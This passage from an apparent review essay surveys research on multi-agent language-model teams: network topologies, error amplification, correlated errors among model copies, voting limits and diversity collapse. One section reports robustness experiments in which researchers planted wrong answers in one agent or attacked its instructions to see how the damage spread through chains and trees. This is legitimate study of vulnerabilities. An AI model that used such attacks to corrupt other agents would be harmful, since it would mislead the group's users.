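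This team's hub planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had, and about three-quarters of the changes it ordered were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and rerun the experiment, but did not. Their result is therefore weak evidence against hubs in general, but it shows what can happen when a parent assigns work without knowing what its workers can do.

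### Two ways to count errors

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a hub amplifies them only 4.4 times because it checks results before using them. These figures do not mean that the teams got 17 or four times as many tasks wrong.

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures at trace level, from the text that agents produced during each run. These figures describe the extra work caused by coordination failures. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3.

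| | Single agent | Independent | Hub | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns of reasoning per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Errors, trace level | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Errors, task level | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The last row is calculated from the first. Its figures are mostly below the range Kim and colleagues report, perhaps because they averaged differently. The success rates also seem to leave out SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, since they match the averages for the other four benchmarks. Over all six, the hub team's success rate falls to about 44%, against 45.5% for a single agent.

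It is hard to say what the trace-level figure measures. It is supposed to capture work caused by coordination failures, yet independent agents score by far the highest on it, even though they never coordinate and Kim and colleagues found no such failures among them. In the regression, the figure had no detectable effect of its own on success.

The regression explains 37.3% of the variation in success on data held back from the fitting. Nearly all of that comes from the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, which explain 36.0% without any measure of coordination. One reason is that Kim and colleagues used a single value per arrangement for measures such as error amplification, so 260 runs supply only five different values. The formula chose the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, but it did worse on three newer models that they tested on web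 navigation. It picked the hybrid team for all three, and the hybrid was never the best:

| Model | Single agent | Hub | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The two models that were weaker alone gained more from working in a team, as the saturation rule predicts. Peer teams did better with one model, hub teams did better with another, and the two kinds of team tied with GPT-5.2.

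Teams of different shapes also fail in different ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, studied 851 recorded runs in which earlier researchers had labelled the failures. In layered systems, where each stage passes its work to the next, agents were unusually likely to withhold information or ignore what they received. In hub systems, failures were concentrated in checking results. In systems where all agents wrote to a shared store, later agents tended to reinterpret what earlier ones had meant.

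We would expect the layered failures if each person in a tree has to judge whether a fact is worth passing on. The 851 runs came from different software packages, which might explain some of the differences. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they built all the shapes within one package.

### How wrong and right answers spread

Links between agents can spread mistakes as well as correct answers. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately by planting answers. Six copies of GPT-3.5, each with a different role, answered multiple-choice questions together. The links ran one way, so each agent answered after reading the responses of the agents that linked to it.

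Shen and colleagues took 500 questions the group had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the group's final answer changed. They then took 500 questions the group had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. They repeated both tests on networks ranging from a chain to a complete network.

Planted errors and planted correct answers both had the most effect in the complete network. Errors had up to 19% less effect in the chain, and correct answers had 10.5% more effect in the complete network than in the chain. These percentages understate the difference, because the researchers divided each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. On average, this multiplies the effects by about 0.80 in a chain of six agents and 0.45 in a complete network of six. If we undo the adjustment and assume that all agents have similar effects, a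 planted answer, wrong or right, changed the outcome about twice as often in the complete network.

Extra links help only if agents that are right persuade others more often than agents that are wrong do. Accuracy was highest at intermediate link densities. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good network gives accurate agents many links and unreliable ones few. But a designer usually doesn't know in advance which agents will be right.

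Chains can also be vulnerable. When the researchers attacked one agent's instructions in a later test with the newer model GPT-4o, accuracy in simple networks such as chains and trees fell by up to 11.8%. One possible reason is that everything in a chain passes through each agent in turn, so the damage depends heavily on which agent is attacked.

*Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration via System One-Guided Computational Division of Labor* (2026) compares fixed network shapes on six sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It credits the first four shapes below to Qian and colleagues, whose system MacNet arranges agents in one-way networks without loops.

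| Arrangement (GPT-4o) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 82.2% |
| Tree | 83.4% |
| One model sampled several times, most common answer | 83.9% |
| Chain | 84.5% |
| Random network | 85.3% |
| Debate among agents | 87.5% |
| Network designed for each question | 91.4% |

The random network, the only irregular one of the four, had the best average. This is modest support for irregular networks, since the random network beat the chain by only 0.8 points and each of the four shapes was best on at least one set of questions. The tree did slightly worse than asking one model repeatedly and taking a vote, which needs no communication. The four shapes differed by at most 3.2 points, less than the 6.1-point gap between the random network and a network designed for each question. The designed networks came from Shen and colleagues' own method, which they trained on 40 to 60 sample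 questions.

Every agent in these tests sees the whole question, so the agents are searching in parallel. The results are informative about trees in which the root gives several workers the same question, but much less so about trees in which it divides a question among them.

### Between a hub and peers

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, divided questions among agents and gradually shifted the work from a hub to peers. They used one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents throughout. In their hub system, the hub plans the work, chooses workers and reviews the results. In their peer system, an agent can do a piece of work, split it, or forward it to another agent.

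A parameter, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the hub system gets the whole question, and at 1, the peer system does. In between, a coordinator breaks the question into parts and sends each part to one of the two systems at random. Up to 0.5, the parts are small and each goes to the peers with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5, the parts are larger and the probability is 2*d* − 1, so it rises from zero again. The coordinator also passes on the results of earlier parts that a later part depends on, so workers are less isolated than in HCH.

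Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings. The peer system also had a memory of earlier practice questions, drawn from either BBH (reasoning puzzles) or MMLU-Pro (academic exam questions). On five of the six combinations of questions and memory, at least one intermediate setting beat both extremes.

| Questions | Hub, whole question | Hub, question split first | Best middle setting | Chance of a part going to peers there | Peers, whole question |
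|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | nearly 100% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 20% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH memory | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 100% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro memory | 70.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 50% or nearly 0% (a tie) | 64.3% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | nearly 0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | nearly 0% | 4.2% |

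A middle setting on the dial usually sends almost every part of a question to one system, either the hub or the peers. The best settings followed this pattern except on AIME, where the best setting sent a fifth of the parts to the peers, and on MMLU-Pro, where one of two tied settings sent half. The settings that used almost only one system differ from the ends of the dial mainly because the coordinator split the question first. The third column shows the effect of splitting, since almost every part still goes to the hub at *d* = 0.0001. Accuracy rose by 7.5 to 53 points in five of the six rows and fell slightly on AIME.

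This is some of the best evidence here that dividing a question can help, as factored cognition proposes. Peng and colleagues caution that the middle settings also changed how the parts were carried out and combined, so they cannot say how much of the gain is due to splitting alone. The study also compares the best of 13 middle settings with the two end settings, which favours the middle. On MMLU-Pro with the BBH memory, the winning margin was 1.5 points, while individual runs at the peer end varied by up to 2 points around their average.

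Larger parts leave more decisions to the agents that receive them, and in all six rows accuracy varied more between runs with large parts than with small ones. The variance with large parts ranged from 1.1 times as high on BBH to four times as high on SMFR.

### Lead agents and workers in practice

Developers who sell multi-agent systems mostly use a lead agent that hands work to others. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which described its research system in 2025. According to *The Harness Effect* (2026), Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On Anthropic's research tests, token use accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance.

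By those figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. If tokens account for most of the difference in performance, a single agent given as many tokens might do as well. Studies that equalize spending have mixed results. Yang and Shi summarize work by Tran and Kiela, in which a single agent did best or tied at every budget except the smallest. *SwarmBench* (2026) reports that a lead agent with helpers beat a single agent on three of four tasks at equal cost, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the lead and the single agent. The lead could choose among helpers with different abilities, while the single agent could only revise its own work until the money ran out, which may explain part of the team's advantage.

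Developers are more cautious about using teams of agents for programming. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, quotes Anthropic's observation that most coding tasks have "fewer truly parallelizable tasks than research". It recommends a single agent unless a project has a phase of broad exploration that helpers can clearly do in parallel. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, in which teams improved performance on finance questions but not on software repairs.

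### Newer models finish sooner with a team

Two studies used GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than any in Kim and colleagues' main comparison. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), single agents and teams looked for low-cost plans for eight power systems. Their plans cost the same for five systems, and the teams' plans cost slightly more for the other three.

*RoboTeam* (2026) compared four ways of controlling groups of robot arms: a single agent, a hierarchy, a network of peers, and an adaptive system that creates helpers only when there is work to share. Each completed 27 to 29 tasks. On a typical task, the three multi-agent systems were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest groups of arms, a typical task took the single agent 22 hours and the hierarchy 5.5 hours.

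A comparison of success alone would have missed this advantage. It required more tokens. The hierarchy used 1.9 times as many as the adaptive system and the peers 1.7 times as many, but they were only 1.3 and 1.2 times as fast. On a typical task, the agents exchanged 471 messages in the hierarchy, 421 among peers and 184 in the adaptive system.

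## Groups made of copies of one model

In most of the agent teams described so far, the members were copies of one model with different instructions. The people in the network experiments, by contrast, started from different guesses, made different mistakes and copied each other loosely. A sparse network helps a group by preserving these differences, so it can do little for members who all start with the same idea.

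Copies also lack some human weaknesses. Shaw blamed part of the wheel's trouble on boredom among the people at the rim, but a model that receives the rules and the full history afresh for every move does not get tired or bored over successive rounds. Its attention is still limited, however, and a copy with many contacts has more text to read. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, found that agents took longer to use their contacts' discoveries when everyone could see everyone, and suggest longer prompts as one explanation. A language model at the hub can therefore still become saturated.

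### What shared errors cost

Different mistakes matter most when a group votes or averages, because independent errors partly cancel and shared ones do not. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for repeated answers from a language model. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that it is right. One score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to

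p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of independent scores varies this much when their number is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Sixteen copies with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent voters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Error correlation | 4 voters | 16 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
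| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Copies can have correlated errors without ever communicating. Suppose 70% of the questions on a test are easy for a model, which gets each of them right 90% of the time. On the other 30%, it usually gives the same plausible wrong answer and is right only 10% of the time. A single copy scores 66% on average. If fifteen copies vote, they get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, and score 70%. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 66% of the time on every question would score about 90%. The correlation between two copies over the whole test is 0.6, even though their errors on any given question are independent.

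*Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as more copies vote, the share of questions the majority gets wrong approaches the share on which a single copy is right less than half the time.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores which wrong answer each voter gave. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that the right answer can win with a minority of votes when the wrong votes are scattered. If six of sixteen copies solve an arithmetic problem and the other ten give ten different wrong numbers, the right answer wins easily. This doesn't help on a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option, where the wrong votes can gather on that option.

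### How much models' errors overlap

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the overlap on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models before any communication. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 1,000 is off by two if the truth is 100,000.

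Across all questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.1 independent voters. On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was often far from the truth, so averaging thirty copies only estimated that typical answer more precisely. The average of thirty copies was more accurate than one copy by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' answers had centred on the truth for each question, the improvement would have been 74–79%.

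Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones, but this bias explained only about a sixth of the shared error. The models were fairly small, mostly under 15 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič ran them without extended reasoning.

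Larger models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's vote scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

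Kohli puts the effective number of voters for people at between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets, so human errors overlap too, but apparently less. The comparison favours people, though, because the right answer was whatever most annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; not the Kim who compared team architectures) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cannot replace ρ in the formula because they leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Voting works better than the formula predicts when wrong answers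 are scattered across different options, but these results show that models' wrong answers often coincide.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern holds, mixing models from different companies will become less useful as the models improve.

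Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including many that the majority vote got wrong.

### Sixteen copies in the oil game

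He and colleagues tested the effect of network structure by having sixteen separate instances of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play Mason and Watts's oil game. Unlike models whose isolated answers are combined by voting or averaging, each player saw its contacts' past choices and earnings in every round, along with its own and the rules. The researchers told each player that it was one member of a network and should maximize its own total. They ran 480 games, using the eight original networks and 60 new maps at three levels of ruggedness.

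The copies chose the exact centre of the map on 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so a group of sixteen players usually tested only one spot. On the most rugged maps, about 5% of spots score 80 or more out of 100. Sixteen random choices would find at least one of these spots 56% of the time, but sixteen players choosing the same spot have no better chance than one player. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not predict where the other players would start, but they cannot rule out a simple preference for the middle of a grid.

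Path length had no detectable effect on these groups. The researchers then replayed the games, adding one sentence to the first-round instructions to tell the model to choose its first spot at random.

| | Copies, default | Copies, random start | People (on other maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average payoff per extra step of path length | −0.41 | −1.37 | −4.65 |
| p-value, counting each game separately | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
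| Moves close to a contact's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Correlation between a player's copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Games in which someone found a spot worth 99 or more | 25–54% | 62–76% | not comparable |

The extra sentence, which told the copies to start in different places, raised the average payoff by 9.44 points. It also restored a small advantage for short paths, with a difference of about 2.3 points between the two extreme networks. The gain from the sentence was about four times the gain from choosing the best of the eight networks.

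The copies imitated each other more than people did. People who imitated more tended to earn more, but this link was weak among the copies. By the last round, the average distance between two copies was two or three cells, compared with ten between two people. Once nearly everyone is in the same place, a contact's report contains little that a player doesn't already know. That would explain why the network affected total earnings in the early rounds but not by the last.

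Lazer and Friedman's model predicts that a group that copies this readily should do better in a slow network when the map is rugged. He and colleagues found no sign of this at any level of ruggedness, possibly because none of their eight networks is very slow. Even the slowest has an average path length of 3.87, so news of a good spot can reach most players within about four rounds. On Lazer and Friedman's line of 100 people, it can take 99 rounds to get from one end to the other.

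These results come from one model with one prompt template and one reasoning setting, and another model might not start at the centre. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for a slow network to overtake a faster one. Mason and Watts's maps are not public, so He and colleagues could compare the copies with people on behaviour and on the direction of the network's effect, but not on points earned.

### Copies with different histories

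Copies of one model do not always start with the same choice. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had sixteen copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash play a naming game on the same eight networks. In each round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. In 2,000 test prompts without any history, the model chose all ten letters about equally often. The researchers shuffled the list for each decision, so no one letter was always in the middle for every copy to pick.

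They varied the memory of the agents, who could see their last two, five or ten interactions, and ran 432 games of 1,600 rounds. Four of the networks had short paths. The other four had longer paths and tighter clusters. (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these "centralized", although every agent has three contacts and there is no hub.)

| | Short paths, memory of 2 | Short paths, memory of 10 | Clustered, memory of 2 | Clustered, memory of 10 |
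|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Rounds until the group settled | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |

A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing much, even if several remained. Clustered groups with long memories settled quickly because each cluster agreed on its own letter and kept it. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched least often because their contacts gave them conflicting signals, and a longer memory made this worse.

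Identical models with different histories can therefore keep different habits, and clustering preserves those habits much as it preserves different solutions among people. The experiment could not show whether this improves a group's work, because all ten letters were equally good. In a pooling task, where members need a shared vocabulary, separate local names would probably hurt performance.

### Producing new ideas

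Nisioti and colleagues had six copies of GPT-3.5 play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to discover new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Each copy had 200 attempts. In one arrangement, every copy saw all the others' attempts. In the other, the copies worked in three pairs whose members occasionally visited another pair.

The partly connected groups discovered more items, as Derex and Boyd's human groups had, but only when the program gave each discovery to the discoverer's contacts. When the copies had to act on what they read, the two networks did equally well. The copies were slow to make items their contacts had already found, the reverse of He and colleagues' result, probably because the tasks differ. A player can copy a drilling spot by repeating two numbers, but using a growing list of recipes requires picking out the helpful ones. GPT-3.5 is also an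 old model that, alone, explored the game no better than a program that combined items at random, so the experiment is mainly evidence about the copying rule the researchers added.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups write research proposals. The groups were mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3 with different roles, and each arrangement held 50 discussions on each of 20 topics. The researchers measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains, so 50 near-identical proposals would score about 1.

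Raising the group size from three to seven reduced the score per member from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by group size gives about 3.1 and 3.3 distinct ideas, so the four extra agents added very little. Giving the copies different expertise did not help by itself. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five role arrangements, while groups of early-career researchers without senior members scored 8.08, the highest. The less varied proposals got higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 awarded those marks itself, so they are weak evidence.

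Variety increased when agents wrote their ideas alone before talking, which produced the most varied initial proposals, and when they were split into subgroups, which kept them criticizing each other for longer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how the agents interact rather than from the model. Their results with GPT-5.1 fit this less well, since its proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every arrangement they tried. Changing who talks to whom does not add new ideas when all copies favour the same few.

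### Making copies differ

A designer who wants a varied group has to know what its members share. A small change is enough to vary copies that have the same starting point, but if they share a mistaken belief, something has to change that belief.

Giving each copy a random starting point easily solves the problem of identical starts, provided that the group can then measure how good each result is, as players in the oil game can. Randomness helps much less when the copies share the same beliefs. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, the accuracy of their teams changed by about 1% at most.

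Giving the copies different instructions also did not clearly improve results in one test. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave eight copies of gpt-oss-120b fifty problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and took a vote weighted by the copies' confidence. With identical instructions, the group solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of instructions, in which some copies had to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first, led to scores of 40, 40 and 38, which are within the normal variation between runs. A smaller model under the same conditions solved 31, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of instructions.

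Nitarach explains the result by arguing that random sampling already makes the copies' errors independent. The evidence does not support this, because the formula Nitarach used to estimate the correlation on each problem always gives −1/(n − 1) for n copies, whatever they answer. The result does not depend on this explanation.

Mixing different models has better support. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports that it was the only change tested that raised the limit on how much extra agents could contribute. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made only of the best model, since a weaker partner adds its own errors along with its differences. Mixing is therefore most useful when the best model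 for the job is unknown.

Delaying communication keeps copies' answers apart for longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna model what happens when agents read each other's answers and revise their own. Suppose each contact who holds the majority answer wins over a dissenter with probability a. After τ rounds with k contacts, the share of the original disagreement that remains is about

(1 − a)^(kτ)

With a = 0.1, an agent that reads four others for three rounds and one that reads two others for six rounds both keep about 28% of their disagreement. Halving the number of links therefore has the same effect as halving the number of rounds, and a sparse network only delays agreement. The measurements closely matched this prediction. The model assumes that agents read randomly chosen others each time, so it doesn't cover fixed subgroups whose members read only each other.

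Delay is useful only if the copies would find something different while working apart. On multiple-choice questions, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed almost completely before they had talked, so there was no diversity to preserve. On arithmetic problems with open answers, thirty copies still gave the equivalent of about six different answers after each had revised its own alone, and fewer than two after a debate. Yet debate generally changed accuracy by at most three percentage points compared with solitary revision. In the Fermi study, three rounds of debate removed 93% of the spread between copies' answers but left their shared error almost unchanged. The case for delay is stronger when copies search and can score what they find, as Bernstein and colleagues' groups did with their routes, but none of these studies of copies tried intermittent contact on such a task.

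Checking answers well may help more than adding variety. According to organizers' figures cited by Nitarach, gpt-oss-120b produced a correct answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45 of the competition's 50 problems, six more than the group of eight solved by voting. A checker that could recognize correct answers would have gained most of those six. This ability to recognize a correct answer is the demonstrability condition from the studies of human groups. Another copy is a poor checker because it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially ones from its own company. Running a program or substituting a solution back into the problem avoids this because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment.
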